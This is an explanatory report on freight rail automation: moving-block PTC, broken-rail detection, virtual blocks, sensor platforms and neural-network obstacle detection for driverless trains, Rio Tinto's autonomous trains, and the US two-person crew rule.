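The FRA and the railroads began research on such a system, called Positive Train Location, in the early 2010s. They wanted to locate both ends of a train to within 1.2 meters with 99.999999997 percent confidence, which is accurate enough to tell which of two parallel tracks the train is on. Researchers achieved this accuracy at the front of the train but could not do so affordably at the rear.

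The last car caused part of the difficulty. It may block up to half of the sky from a satellite receiver mounted on its back end, and it also reflects satellite signals, which distorts the measured position. The device then has to send its position to the front by radio, which is required to work on trains up to five miles long. In early tests, the car blocked the direct radio path, and the reflected signals interfered with each other. Vieira and colleagues expected a revised design to overcome these problems.

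The office must also confirm that no unknown train is between two trains that are reporting their positions. The design for Full Moving Block therefore includes a safety computer that tracks every train from when it enters PTC territory until it leaves.

### Finding broken rails

Track circuits can reveal a broken rail only when the block is empty. A train's wheels connect the two rails electrically, which keeps the current from reaching the far end, just as a break would. An ordinary circuit therefore cannot show whether a rail has broken behind a train that is still in the block, which is one reason the next train may enter only at restricted speed.

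Kindt and colleagues tested a circuit that also measures current at the sending end. Current flows along one rail, through the train's last axle and back along the other rail, but almost none flows if a rail behind the train is broken. On a 24,000-foot test section in Pueblo, the lowest current with intact rails was about 0.5 amps, and with a simulated break at the far end it was close to zero.

A partial break is harder to detect. On a 12,000-foot section, the current was 0.55 amps with intact rails and 0.43 amps when a 1-ohm resistor bridged the break to imitate broken ends that still touched. The equipment would need a threshold that detects such breaks without false alarms.

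Combined with dependable rear-of-train location, this circuit would reduce the gap between trains by 20 to 46 percent compared with basic Quasi-Moving Block, depending on the type of train. But once a second train enters the block, its axles prevent the circuit from checking the track ahead, so the circuit isn't good enough for Full Moving Block.

Khasenye, Polivka and colleagues (2024), in *Full Moving Block Concept and Requirements Specification for Railroad Operations*, consider three options:

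- **A detector at the rear of each train.** This is the most mature option. It checks the rails the train has just passed over, which is useful because most rails that break do so under a train.
- **A detector at the front.** This would check the track ahead, but Vieira and colleagues found no system that could see beyond a train's braking distance, which can be a couple of miles.
- **Trackside equipment without fixed blocks.** A fiber-optic cable, for example, can pick up the sound of a rail breaking under a train, but nobody had made this fail-safe for train control.

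A rear detector cannot find a rail that breaks after the train has passed. Vieira and colleagues therefore expected railroads using this option to keep their existing track circuits, which would reduce the savings from removing trackside equipment.

It also would not detect a rollout, in which unattended cars roll from a siding onto the main track. These cars do not report their positions, so the office would get no warning of them. Kindt and colleagues found that rollouts were the only hazard that would notably increase risk with their new circuit, because the following train could be moving much faster when it met the cars. They considered the added risk acceptable with precautions, such as a derail or detector at each hand-operated switch. Where a switch had neither, PTC would enforce restricted speed.

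### Virtual blocks

Railroads could also shorten the gap between trains by dividing each block electronically. *Virtual Block Track Circuit Assessment Report* (Li, Polivka and colleagues, 2023) describes tests of equipment from the signal supplier Alstom that divides one block into four without adding hardware at the new boundaries.

A device at each end of the block sends pulses of current through the rails. The current is weaker when the nearest axle is farther away, because it has to travel through more rail. The device uses the current's strength to estimate the distance to the train, adds a safety buffer, and calculates which of the four virtual blocks are clear.

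PTC's existing trackside radios can report each virtual block as if it had its own signal. The railroad adds each virtual signal's location to the track database, and the locomotive's computer treats it like any other signal, so neither the onboard system nor the office system needs modification. The railroad still has to install the circuit equipment and reconfigure the trackside radio units.

The team tested the system in Pueblo from June to September 2022 on two 2.25-mile blocks, using a train with one locomotive and nine cars. In most tests, the equipment correctly showed which virtual blocks were clear, and it detected simulated broken rails behind the train. Twice, when the train accelerated, the system stopped using virtual blocks and reverted to treating the block as a whole. It also reverted more often when the track had recently become wet. Reverting is safe, but it removes the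 capacity benefit.

The safety buffer involves a similar tradeoff. With the largest buffer the team tried, no virtual block cleared until the train had left the whole physical block.

The headway figures were calculated because a test with one short train could not measure how closely two trains could follow each other. They compare Enhanced Overlay PTC with and without virtual blocks, so a railroad would need to adopt Enhanced Overlay as well as virtual blocks. The table shows some of the results.

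| Train | Block length | Headway without virtual blocks | Headway with them | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freight, 60 mph | 1.2 miles | 4.99 miles | 4.39 miles | 12% |
| Freight, 60 mph | 2.5 miles | 6.29 miles | 5.04 miles | 20% |
| Freight, 60 mph | 4.5 miles | 8.29 miles | 6.04 miles | 27% |
| Passenger, 59 mph | 4.5 miles | 5.69 miles | 3.44 miles | 40% |

In each case, the reduction is half a block, although the virtual blocks are only a quarter of a block long. This is probably because, in the basic design, each device reports on the half of the block nearest it. The device at the far end cannot detect anything beyond the front of an approaching train, so it cannot report that the track behind the train is clear until the train leaves the block.

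The calculation assumes ideal conditions, with trains following each other at constant speed. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Virtual Block Track Circuit Assessment* (2022) predicts smaller gains on a real network and recommends further tests, including some in rapidly changing conditions such as heavy rain.

### Are the remaining changes "minimal"?

Khasenye and colleagues concluded that railroads could build Full Moving Block on the existing PTC system and Quasi-Moving Block "with minimal incremental changes." Their evidence is good for the computers and messages. The current onboard hardware should be able to run the new software, and the current office hardware should also be sufficient for Quasi-Moving Block. Full Moving Block would use the same 220 megahertz radios, change or add 11 key message types, and leave the others as they are.

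But the claim assumes Quasi-Moving Block is already in place, though railroads would have to build it first. It also treats rear-of-train location and broken-rail detection largely as separate systems that connect to PTC. Khasenye and colleagues describe broken-rail detection as the most challenging part of the move to Full Moving Block. Their preliminary safety analysis found no major hazard that railroads could not reduce to an acceptable level, but any railroad planning to use the system would have to extend the analysis.

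Radio capacity is also less certain. Vieira and colleagues thought the existing frequencies might be enough, but today's PTC was already using more capacity than predicted in some places. "Minimal" fairly describes the changes PTC's messages and computers would need once Quasi-Moving Block exists, but not all the work needed to get from today's railroad to Full Moving Block.

The overlay is still the system in widespread use. Enhanced Overlay needs no new equipment, so it is ready in principle, but the FRA's research reports describe it as a proposal and do not identify any line using it. Virtual blocks have reached field testing. The published work on Quasi-Moving Block and Full Moving Block consists of designs, specifications, simulations and tests of individual parts.

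Positive Train Location may be further along. In Vantuono's 2022 article, Sam Alibrahim, who led the FRA's train control research, said the largest freight railroads were deploying it. He did not say how many trains had it or whether those trains could already report the position of their last car with the certainty that Full Moving Block requires.

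## What would have to be added before a freight train could drive itself?

Besides the speed and movement limits that PTC enforces, a self-driving freight train would need software to control the throttle and brakes, sensors to monitor the track, and a way to do the jobs that crews now do on the ground. Railroads already use driving software over much of their mileage. The sensors are far less advanced, and the work on the ground may be the hardest part to automate.

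### Three systems and one hazard

In 2018, the North American railroads began designing an automated train that any of them could run on any other's equipped track. The design keeps PTC and energy management as separate systems and adds a support system, which monitors the surroundings and the train itself. On the locomotive, the support system has two main parts. The first, the sensor platform, consists of cameras, other sensors, and software that interprets their data. It reports hazards but does not control the train. The second, a program called the executive, receives the reports and starts the train's response.

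Hunter (2024), in *Automated Train Operations Sensor Platform Framework Requirements*, considers a trespasser who comes into view about 1,000 feet ahead as a train rounds a curve. Stoehr and colleagues explain how the rest of the train would respond to a hazard. Together, the two accounts give these steps:

1. The sensors detect an object. The sensor platform uses PTC's track map, the train's position and its route to work out whether the object is in the train's path.
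2. The platform classifies the object as a person and calculates how far ahead the train would reach it.
3. The platform reports this to the executive at once, without waiting for its next regular message.
4. The executive sounds the horn through the locomotive's own controls, because PTC does not handle that response.
5. If the train has to stop, the executive sends PTC the type of hazard and its location, and PTC enforces the stop.
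6. The platform keeps tracking the person and updates its report when the path is clear.

In Hunter's example, the horn is enough. The trespasser steps off the track and the train continues.

At high speed, the horn would usually matter more than the brakes. A train going 50 mph would reach a trespasser 1,000 feet ahead in under 14 seconds. With the braking figures used earlier, the brakes would take hold after 10 seconds, and the train would still be going about 48 mph when it reached the person. At 20 mph, the same train would stop about 50 feet short.

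If PTC still held the brakes on until the train stopped, a train that braked for every trespasser would often stop for people who had already stepped aside. Hunter leaves the choice of response to other parts of the system, so the railroads would still need rules for when to sound the horn and when to stop.

The design would change PTC's role slightly, because PTC would also have to accept limits from another computer on the locomotive. Given a hazard's location, PTC could use its existing braking calculation.

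The support system would also monitor the train for problems such as a failed horn, dangerous forces between the cars, or a shortage of compressed air for the brakes. The air can run short if an engineer applies and releases the brakes too often on a long descent. The software would also need the outside temperature, because crews have to apply the brakes periodically in freezing weather to keep ice off the brake shoes.

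Office staff would deal with situations the train could not resolve, and they could request pictures, video or sound from it. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Automated Train Operation Interface Requirements Specification Development Summary Report* (2023) describes work on standard messages between the trains, the system these staff would use and the PTC back office.

### The software that already drives

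Driving a long freight train is difficult partly because its cars do not all move together. The couplings have some slack, and one end of the train may be climbing a hill while the other is going down. If the engineer changes power or braking too sharply, the cars pull apart or run into each other, and the force can break a coupler.

According to Gebhardt (2025), in *Written Testimony of Wabtec Corporation, on Behalf of the Railway Supply Institute*, Wabtec's Trip Optimizer energy management system calculates in advance the best speed for each part of the trip, using the terrain, the train's make-up, the speed limits and the operating conditions. It can then work the throttle and dynamic brakes to follow that plan. Gebhardt, Wabtec's chief technology officer, puts the fuel saving at 10 percent. Norfolk Southern's system can save up to 8 percent, based on an emissions figure in Trellis, a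 business news site.

The software has gradually taken over more of the driving. Wabtec's *Powering Sustainable Rail* explains that the first version controlled only the throttle. Later versions added control of the dynamic brakes, then advice to the engineer on using the air brakes. The software can now also control locomotives at different places in a long train separately, so those at the front can brake while those at the rear still push.

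PTC data make the plan more useful. Wabtec says Trip Optimizer adjusts its plan as signals and speed restrictions change. If the dispatcher imposes a slow order 10 miles ahead, for example, the software can let the train lose speed gradually instead of braking hard near the restriction.

US freight railroads now routinely use energy management software. Union Pacific (2026) reports using it for about 70 percent of its train-miles. According to Changemakr's *How cruise control and book-and-claim can decarbonize US railroads*, Norfolk Southern has equipped its whole active fleet with software that drives for most of a trip. In January 2024, Wabtec counted 12,000 locomotives equipped with its Trip Optimizer software, which had by then controlled trains for more than a billion miles worldwide.

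The engineer still switches the system on and takes over when it cannot continue. Norfolk Southern's software starts driving only at around 10 mph, so a person has to bring the train up to that speed. Trip Optimizer can also stop driving if the engineer misses a request for information, as happened in the simulator sessions described earlier.

Wabtec sells a feature called Zero to Zero to reduce manual driving. It starts and stops the train, using the air brakes and information about the signals ahead. Wabtec says it also keeps the software in control when the train approaches a restrictive signal. Automatic starting and stopping is probably the most important step toward automatic driving on the main line, because a system that cannot stop and restart a train will always need someone in the cab.

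The software may also handle trains more smoothly than people do. Union Pacific's *Tech on Track* (2025) reports 78 percent fewer "break-in-twos," in which a coupling fails and the train separates, when energy management was engaged, and none on trains carrying containers and trailers. Union Pacific's *Rail Innovation Keeps America's Freight Moving Safely* reports an 81 percent reduction for mixed freight trains in 2025.

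These figures probably overstate the benefit. If engineers take over to start a train, stop it or handle a difficult stretch of track, the manual miles include more of the movements likely to break a coupler. A fairer test would compare the same kinds of trains on the same stretches at similar speeds. Some benefit is believable, since the software is designed for steady control, but Union Pacific's figures don't show that it would do as well in the miles that people still drive.

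Union Pacific is now trying to combine energy management with remote control, which lets an operator move a locomotive without sitting at its controls. It calls the combination Integrated Train Operations. Today, the operator has to coordinate the two systems by hand. In a Supply & Demand Chain Executive article, the company's head of operations says the new system carries out the operator's commands, leaving the operator free to watch the surroundings. The company wants to expand testing to trains in regular service.

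Railway Age's *Journey To ATO* (2019) described Union Pacific as starting "a journey to autonomous operation." Seven years later, the company's public plan still has a person giving the commands and watching the track. To go beyond grade 2 (semi-automatic driving), the railroad would need another way to watch the track.

### What the sensors have to watch

The sensor platform would monitor the space the train is about to pass through and a strip on either side. In one set of tests, researchers defined the train's path as 10 feet wide and reaching 15 feet above the rails. Hunter suggests monitoring about 30 feet on either side of the path, though nobody had set the final dimensions.

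The platform would use PTC's map to locate this space. On a curve, a camera pointed straight ahead may show a field, and at a junction it may show several tracks. The platform would use the train's authorized route to select the track to monitor. Without the map, it might stop a train for a freight car parked safely on an adjacent track.

This makes the platform depend on PTC. Hunter's design lets the sensors refine an object's position but not override the route that the other systems supply. If the map or the train's position were wrong, the platform could monitor the wrong track while PTC enforced the wrong limits. The platform would also work only on track that railroads had mapped for PTC, which leaves out many yards and industrial sidings.

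The platform would have to identify people, vehicles, livestock, railroad equipment, and fusees (warning flares used by railroad workers). It would report anything else that might be dangerous as an unknown hazard. It would look for fire, soil or water over the rails, and rails that had spread too far apart. At low speed, it would check the position of any switch that had stopped reporting to PTC. At road crossings, it would check that the gates had come down.

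To decide how far ahead the sensors should reach, Stoehr and colleagues simulated 20 combinations of train and slope, with 100 runs of each. They chose combinations that would be hard to stop, and every train started at 20 mph. The worst was a loaded 135-car train going down a 1.7 percent slope, which took an average of 1,392 feet to stop. Two standard deviations above the average was 1,753 feet. They rounded this up to 2,000 feet and doubled it to meet the half-the-view rule for restricted speed:

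2,000 × 2 = 4,000 feet

Hunter later used a shorter distance, 3,000 feet, based on a coal train that needed 1,500 feet to stop on a 1 percent slope. The train in the earlier simulations would not have the same margin, because half of 3,000 feet is enough for its average stop but not for its 1,753-foot stop. Sensors could meet the shorter requirement more easily, but trains on steeper slopes might then have to go slower than 20 mph.

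Both figures apply only at restricted speed. At normal track speed, Stoehr and colleagues thought it unlikely that locomotive sensors could always detect a hazard in time for the train to stop. Engineers have the same problem, so the railroads ask only that the platform do at least as well as a crew.

Even at 4,000 feet, a person would appear small in a camera's picture. If the picture were 5,000 pixels across and covered an angle of 20 degrees, for example, a person half a meter wide would be about six pixels wide. A narrower view would make the person larger in the picture but could miss someone approaching from the side, or the track on a curve.

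Stoehr and colleagues reviewed the sensors on sale at the time and concluded that no single type would be enough.

| Sensor | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera | Shows shape, size and color; a pair can measure distance | Rain, snow or dirt can block the view |
| Thermal camera | Picks out people, animals, engines and fires by their heat | Usually gives a less detailed picture |
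| Near-infrared camera | Works through haze, and in darkness with its own light source | Dirt on the lens still blocks it |
| Lidar, which measures distance with a laser | Gives precise positions and shapes | The products they reviewed reached only about 390 to 705 feet |
| Radar | Reaches for miles and works better in bad weather | Gives less information about what an object is |

Combining several types of sensor would help when one works badly, as an ordinary camera does in fog. The equipment would also have to check itself. In Hunter's design, the platform will not finish starting up if a sensor is covered, and if mud covers one during the trip, the platform reports that it can no longer work fully. The other systems then have to slow or stop the train, and someone could have to come and clean the sensor.

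### Ten neural networks and 266 pictures

In *Automated Train Operations (ATO) Sensor Platform Data Analysis Rapid Prototype*, Dvorak, Vencius and colleagues (2024) tested whether existing software could recognize people well enough for this job. They did the work in 2021 and 2022, so their results show the starting point, not what current software can do.

One study compared ten neural networks, programs that learn from examples. Each network learned from 406 pictures, half with a person and half without, and then classified 266 new ones. The networks missed between 12 and 44 percent of the people. They also detected a person in 2 to 24 percent of the pictures that had none.

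The team then combined the most accurate network overall with two others that did well on the pictures the first had got wrong.

| Method | People missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate network alone | 16% | 2% |
| Network that missed the fewest people | 12% | 7% |
| Three networks, when at least two must agree | 10% | 7% |
| Three networks, when one is enough | 4% | 32% |

When any one of the three networks could raise the alarm, the share of people missed fell from 16 percent to 4 percent, but false alarms rose from 2 percent to 32 percent. Requiring two networks to agree avoided most of the false alarms, but it was only slightly better than the single network that missed the fewest people.

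The result would have been much better if the networks had made their mistakes independently. Separately, the three missed 16, 29 and 12 percent of the people. The chance that independent networks would all miss the same person is:

0.16 × 0.29 × 0.12 ≈ 0.006

That is 0.6 percent, but the actual figure was about seven times higher, evidently because some pictures were hard for all three networks. The false alarms overlapped much less. The networks' false alarm rates were 2, 24 and 7 percent. If they had been independent, at least one would have raised a false alarm in 31 percent of the pictures, which is almost exactly what happened. Combining the networks therefore added nearly as many false alarms as if they had been independent, but provided only part of the possible safety benefit.

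The test was also too small and too easy to establish a safety level. Only 133 of the pictures contained people, so a 4 percent miss rate means about five misses, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 9 percent. The team chose the combination partly by its performance on the test pictures, which makes its score higher than it would be on new ones. The pictures came from general collections, and few probably show what a locomotive camera would record, such as a distant person beside a track at dusk.

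Unlike this test, a moving train gives the software many pictures of the same person, so the software could miss someone in one picture and find them in the next. But if darkness or a bush hides the person, the software may miss them in every picture until the train is close. More pictures also create more chances for a false alarm, so the software has to combine them carefully.

### Recognizing a clear track

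A self-driving train would have to detect more than people, because it can hit almost anything. Dvorak and colleagues give the example of an airplane that crash-landed on an active railroad track in January 2022. Software that recognizes only people and vehicles might miss a boulder or a fallen load blocking the line.

The railroads therefore want the platform to confirm that the track is clear, and to treat it as blocked if it cannot. This way, nobody has to list every hazard in advance, but blowing leaves or a plastic bag could stop a train unless the software can also recognize things that are safe to hit.

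The team tried two ways of doing this. One looks for parts of a picture that stand out from their surroundings. In a test scene with two mannequins, three boxes and a vehicle, one version found everything except the child-sized mannequin. The method picked out objects at 4,000 feet in near-infrared pictures, which is encouraging given the proposed range. But it also marked signs and a traffic cone beside the track, so other software would have to identify which objects mattered.

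The other method uses a neural network that compresses each picture into a much smaller set of numbers and then tries to rebuild the picture from them. The network has learned only from pictures of clear track, so it rebuilds clear track well and other things badly. If the rebuilt picture differs enough from the original, something may be blocking the line.

When the researchers pasted a tree trunk, a car and a person into pictures of track, the network left these objects out when it rebuilt the pictures, so comparing each picture with its rebuilt version would reveal them. After they trained it on pictures with shadows as well, it began to rebuild some dark objects as shadows, which could make them harder to detect. The researchers did not establish how well the method works on small or distant objects, and the pasted objects were not to scale. The tests showed that the idea was worth pursuing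 but did not show that it could protect a train.

Railroads could start using such a platform before it could support a driverless train. Hunter describes three phases. The first would only check that the path is clear at speeds below 20 mph. This could help crews running at restricted speed, where PTC does not detect the train ahead. The second would recognize some common objects at higher speeds. Only the third would support unattended trains, at up to 79 mph. This order is sensible because crews could correct the platform's mistakes while railroads collected pictures to improve it.

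### What has happened since

Image recognition has improved greatly since 2022, so older error rates are a poor guide to what a new system could achieve. A railroad would still have to test the new system on its own lines, at night and in bad weather. To support operation at restricted speed, the results should show how far ahead the system reliably detects a person or a standing train, and how often it stops the train when the track is clear.

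The clearest progress in the United States has been in more limited projects. The Congressional Research Service's *Freight Rail Automation* (2026) describes two companies building freight cars that move without a locomotive. In February 2025, Parallel Systems received permission to test its automated cars on a short stretch of railroad in Georgia, though it still has safety problems to solve, especially at road crossings. Intramotev has fitted existing cars with motors and remote control, and they are working at mines in Michigan. A single car or short group of cars should be much easier to stop than a mile-long train, so success with these cars would not show that ordinary freight trains could drive themselves.

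European railroads have tried automatic driving on full-sized freight locomotives. DB Cargo's *Shift2Rail IP 5 ARCC Demonstrator data* describes tests that added automatic driving to the European Train Control System, which does a similar job to PTC. The tests showed that the approach could work, but the software sometimes controlled the train so poorly that the test drivers had to step in. No specification yet covered how automatic driving equipment should work with some of the locomotive's controls.

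Europe's Rail's *ATO Onboard and Remote Supervision Control strict formal model* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in Switzerland, where a freight demonstration between Sion and Sierre exposed gaps in the specifications. Engineers had closed only some of these gaps by August 2026. The remaining specifications were partly open to interpretation, so two suppliers could follow the same document and build equipment that does not work together.

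The safety work is unfinished too. Europe's Rail's *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2026) examines what could happen if the main parts of an automated train failed and lists questions engineers still have to answer. The safety team did not know whether anyone had planned the time and staff to put its requirements into the system's specification. European railroads have gone further than the early US tests did in integrating automatic driving into real freight trains, but they have not finished a general design for running them without drivers.

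### The work outside the cab

Even perfect sensors would not replace everything a crew does. Hunter states that the sensor platform is "not a complete replacement for the train crew." Much of the work that sensors would not replace begins when something goes wrong and the train stops.

A freight train without a crew would need another way to be inspected when its brakes come on unexpectedly. Today, a crew member may have to walk along the train to find the cause. A 10,000-foot train is almost 1.9 miles long, so walking its length at 2 mph over loose stone takes nearly an hour each way. Trackside cameras can inspect passing trains, but a train rarely stops next to one.

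When a coupler breaks and a train separates, someone has to find the break, secure the cars with handbrakes if necessary, replace the broken part and reconnect the air hoses. Union Pacific says crews walk miles to set handbrakes after such a break. Better driving software makes these breaks less common, but a driverless train would still be stuck until someone arrived to repair it.

**Clearing a crossing.** A stopped train can block several roads at once. If it cannot move as a whole, the crew can uncouple it at a crossing and pull the front part forward to open the road. Someone has to be on the ground to uncouple the cars and make sure the ones left behind do not roll away. A delay in opening the road may matter a great deal if an ambulance is waiting.

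After a collision, the crew warns other trains, reports what happened and helps emergency workers, who may need to know what the freight cars contain. A computer could do some of this faster. An immediate automatic warning would be valuable in a collision like the one at Easton, where a second impact soon followed the first. An office could also send a list of the cargo. But with no crew aboard, nobody on the train could check on an injured driver, describe a leak or move undamaged cars away from a fire.

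Railroads could give these jobs to workers who travel by road and look after several trains. A worker based at the middle of a 60-mile stretch, driving at an average of 40 mph, could reach the farthest train in 45 minutes if there is a road to it and the worker is not already busy. That delay might be acceptable for a broken coupler in the desert, but not for a blocked crossing near a hospital. In some cases this could still be better than the present arrangement, because a worker with a truck can carry more tools and may reach the rear of a long train sooner than a conductor on foot.

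A fair comparison would need figures for how often trains stop, what the crew does each time and how long that takes. A railroad could then work out how many traveling workers a line needs and whether they would cost less than the conductors they replaced. Sensors and software could work well and still save little labor if a line needed many of these workers.

In *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements (New Technology and Automated Operations)*, part of its 2024 crew rule, the Federal Railroad Administration concluded that no US railroad had yet shown it was ready to run a reliable system autonomous enough to operate without a crew, or even without a second person to perform a conductor's duties. The agency noted that freight companies had mostly not proposed relying on any system other than PTC.

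### Rio Tinto's driverless trains

The mining company Rio Tinto has run long driverless freight trains in Western Australia since 2019, on a railroad of about 1,200 miles that connects 18 iron ore mines to two ports. The trains travel to a mine, fill their cars and return without a driver aboard. Staff monitor them from Perth, nearly 1,000 miles away. According to the Congressional Research Service, people generally need to be in the cab only when a train enters or leaves a port. Rio Tinto says the system has made its trains faster on average and reduced their fuel use.

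Rio Tinto's automated trains show that a heavy train's length and stopping distance do not rule out automation. Much of the remaining difficulty comes from the railroad the train runs on, and Rio Tinto's is unusually simple.

| Condition | Rio Tinto | Typical US main line |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | One company | Trains often cross between companies |
| Traffic | Almost entirely iron ore | Mixed freight, often with passenger trains |
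| Surroundings | Few people and few road crossings | Towns, farms and many crossings |
| Routes | Few branches or connections | Many junctions, sidings and customers |

Each difference reduces the work. When nearly all trains are alike, the computer can predict their braking more accurately. A single owner can install one system throughout its railroad, while the US design has to work on every company's locomotives and track. When the same trains run between the same few places, designers can prepare for most situations the trains will meet.

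The small number of crossings may matter most. A train that meets fewer cars and people has fewer hazards to detect, and if it stops, it is less likely to block a road. Adding Rio Tinto's software to a US locomotive would not recreate these conditions.

A US railroad could get closer to driverless operation on an isolated mining line with one type of train and few crossings. The Congressional Research Service finds no self-contained long-haul network of this kind in the United States, so the country's first driverless freight trains might run over short distances. Such lines would be useful for testing equipment, but railroads would still have to show that the equipment works in mixed traffic and around the public.

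### What PTC supplies and what is missing

The table compares the tasks of running a freight train with what PTC provides today. "Missing" means PTC does not do the task, although another system may do some of it.

| Function | From PTC | What else a driverless train needs |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the train's position and route | Supplied | More dependable equipment, since no crew can take over |
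| Enforcing signals, speed limits and work zones | Supplied on equipped lines | Higher availability, and protection that stays on during switching work |
| Working the throttle and brakes | Partly supplied: PTC provides limits and emergency intervention | Energy management that can also start, stop and handle unusual movements |
| Moving at restricted speed | Partly supplied: PTC enforces the upper limit | Sensors that measure how far the track is clear |
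| Checking switches | Partly supplied: many report their position | A way to inspect a switch that is not reporting |
| Responding to faulty crossing signals | Partly supplied: PTC can act on a reported fault | Sensors that check the gates as the train approaches |
| Stopping for an obstruction | Partly supplied: PTC can apply the brakes | Sensors to find it and software to decide on the response |
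| Detecting people, vehicles and damaged track | Missing | A sensor platform with proven performance on railroads |
| Sounding the horn and controlling the lights | Missing | A connection from the support system to the locomotive |
| Monitoring forces and air supply along the train | Missing | Energy management and a support system that can respond to faults |
| Inspecting and repairing a stopped train | Missing | Workers who can reach it, or new equipment |
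| Opening blocked crossings and helping in emergencies | Missing | Office staff and people who can reach the scene quickly |

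## Would US rules allow trains with fewer people, or none?

Federal rules let some small freight railroads run trains with one person, and any other freight railroad can ask to do the same. A train with nobody aboard would need a waiver of the two-person rule and probably of several others. The large railroads have fought the two-person rule, partly by arguing that PTC has taken over the second person's main safety job in the cab.

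### How the two-person rule came about

Train crews shrank for decades with no federal rule on their size. The average crew fell from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). Railroads and unions usually set crew size in labor agreements. Because of those agreements, no Class I railroad was running one-person trains in 2024, though some smaller railroads were, according to Vantuono's *FRA Crew Size Rule*.

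The FRA took up the question of crew size after an oil train with a one-person crew derailed and exploded in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013, killing 47 people. The agency asked an advisory committee to review it, but the committee's working group could not agree on recommendations. In the meantime, another oil train hit a derailed grain train near Casselton, North Dakota, and crew members helped keep the fire from getting out of control.

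In March 2016, the FRA proposed a minimum crew of two, with exceptions. It admitted that it had no "reliable or conclusive statistical data" on which crew size was safer. The accidents at Lac-Mégantic and Casselton did not settle the question. Canadian investigators could not conclude that the one-person crew had contributed to the Lac-Mégantic disaster. The trains at Casselton had crews of two and three, so that accident provided evidence only of what extra crew members could do after an accident.

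The FRA withdrew the proposal in May 2019, citing the lack of data and the risk of holding back automation. It also tried to stop states from setting their own minimums. In 2021, the Ninth Circuit appeals court threw out the withdrawal. The court wrote that the agency had gone from proposing a two-person minimum to imposing "a maximum one person train-crew rule," as quoted in FreightWaves' *US Circuit Court rejects FRA's actions on train crew size*. The agency had done so without giving the notice the law requires or answering the safety concerns that most commenters had raised.

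The Federal Railroad Administration proposed a crew size rule again in July 2022 and received about 13,500 comments, more than 98.5 percent of them in favor. Commenters are not a random sample, so the margin probably reflects mainly how well the unions organized. The final rule, *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024), took effect on June 10, 2024.

### Who can run a train with one person

The rule requires two people on most trains. The procedure for a freight railroad that wants to use only one person depends on the railroad's size and on whether the train carries certain hazardous materials.

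| Railroad and operation | What it needs for a one-person crew |
|---|---|
| Smaller railroad, one-person operation at least two years old when the rule took effect | Notice to the FRA; it can keep carrying hazardous materials |
| Smaller railroad, new operation without hazardous materials | Notice to the FRA |
| Smaller railroad, new operation with hazardous materials | FRA approval |
| Class I railroad, any cargo | FRA approval |

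A railroad that gives notice must also adopt rules on radio communication and accident response, and equip the locomotive with an alerter. The alerter sounds an alarm if the engineer has not touched the controls for a while, then applies the brakes if the engineer still does not respond.

Approval takes much more work. The railroad has to cover 15 topics, from top speed to train weight, and submit a risk assessment showing that its plan is "as safe or safer" than a two-person crew. The FRA then takes public comments for 60 days. A railroad that wins approval must send in safety data every year.

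These requirements do not cover some trains, including many that an operator runs by remote control. Kaplan Kirsch's *FRA Issues Final Two Crewmember Rule* lists an exception for passenger trains whose railroad has an approved emergency plan.

Two small railroads have applied to run trains with one-person crews. First Coast Railroad applied in a letter dated May 8, 2025, but the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) did not publish its notice, *Petitions for Special Approval of One-Person Train Crew Operations* (2026), until April 14, 2026. Georgia Central Railway applied on November 7, 2025, for two routes, according to PolicyRisk's *Georgia Trains Seek Solo Operator Approval from Feds* (2026), and its notice came out the same day as First Coast's. The FRA is normally supposed to decide within 120 days, but a petition stays pending until it does, according to the copy of the regulation on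 CustomsMobile. More than 120 days had passed for both petitions before the public could comment, and the FRA does not seem to have announced a decision on either.

The railroads that challenged the rule called its safety test "virtually impossible to satisfy in practice." These petitions will be early evidence of whether that is true, but so far they show only that the process is slow.

### Can PTC replace the second person in the cab?

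While a train is moving, the conductor's main safety job in the cab is to catch the engineer's mistakes, such as a missed signal or speed limit. Railroads argue that PTC now does this.

The Federal Railroad Administration disagreed in its 2024 rule. It said PTC does not perform all the necessary functions in all operating environments, even when combined with software that works like cruise control. It also said PTC covers only about 42 percent of the network, and it pointed to PTC's outages and start-up failures. The agency had earlier listed eight of a conductor's safety functions that PTC does not perform.

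The 42 percent figure is a good reason not to use PTC as grounds for allowing one-person crews everywhere, but it isn't a reason to forbid them on lines that have PTC. The FRA could have written a separate standard for those lines. Instead, it left each railroad to justify its own technology when applying for approval.

On those lines, PTC is very likely a better backup than a conductor for the errors it covers. The 820 violations that four large railroads reported in 2007 and 2008 happened even though their trains normally had a second person aboard. Nobody knows how many other mistakes the conductors caught. Suppose they caught nine out of ten, so that without them the resulting accidents would have risen from six a year to 60. If PTC is off 1 percent of the time and works perfectly otherwise, the expected numbers are:

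| Crew | Accidents a year without PTC | With PTC |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 6 | 0.06 |
| One person | 60 | 0.6 |

One person with PTC would have a tenth as many of these accidents as two people had without it, which supports the railroads' case. But the rule requires a railroad seeking approval to match a two-person crew, and on the same line that crew would have PTC too. Compared with that crew, accidents would rise from 0.06 to 0.6 a year. This is only about one more accident every two years across four large railroads, but there would be some increase as long as conductors catch any mistakes.

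A railroad could remove most of the difference by requiring a one-person train to wait for a second person when PTC fails, instead of continuing under the fallback rules. The engineer would then rarely drive without any backup, but waiting would cause delays and sometimes block a main line.

PTC is a much weaker substitute for a second crew member at restricted speed, because it does not detect the train ahead. In the Restricted Mode collision near Carey, Ohio, the drunk engineer was alone in the cab. The conductor might have applied the emergency brake had they been there too, although the two had been working together that night and the engineer was still driving.

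### The unions' case

Much of the unions' case concerns what happens after a train stops. The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO, a federation of 39 unions, opposes Georgia Central's plan. Its letter, *Petitions for Special Approval of One-Person Train Crew Operations* (2026), lists emergencies, blocked crossings, and mechanical faults that someone has to find and inspect. PTC handles none of these, so making it more reliable would not answer this objection.

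Georgia Central would still use a conductor, but not on board the train. In its risk assessment, the railroad says the conductor would stay close enough for radio contact, protect road crossings and deal with misplaced switches. The unions ask what the railroad would save. If every train still needs its own conductor, the railroad would still be paying two people per train, and perhaps for a truck as well. A conductor who travels by road may save time by reaching the next switch before the train does. But the large saving would come from having one conductor cover several trains, which is difficult while staying close to one of them.

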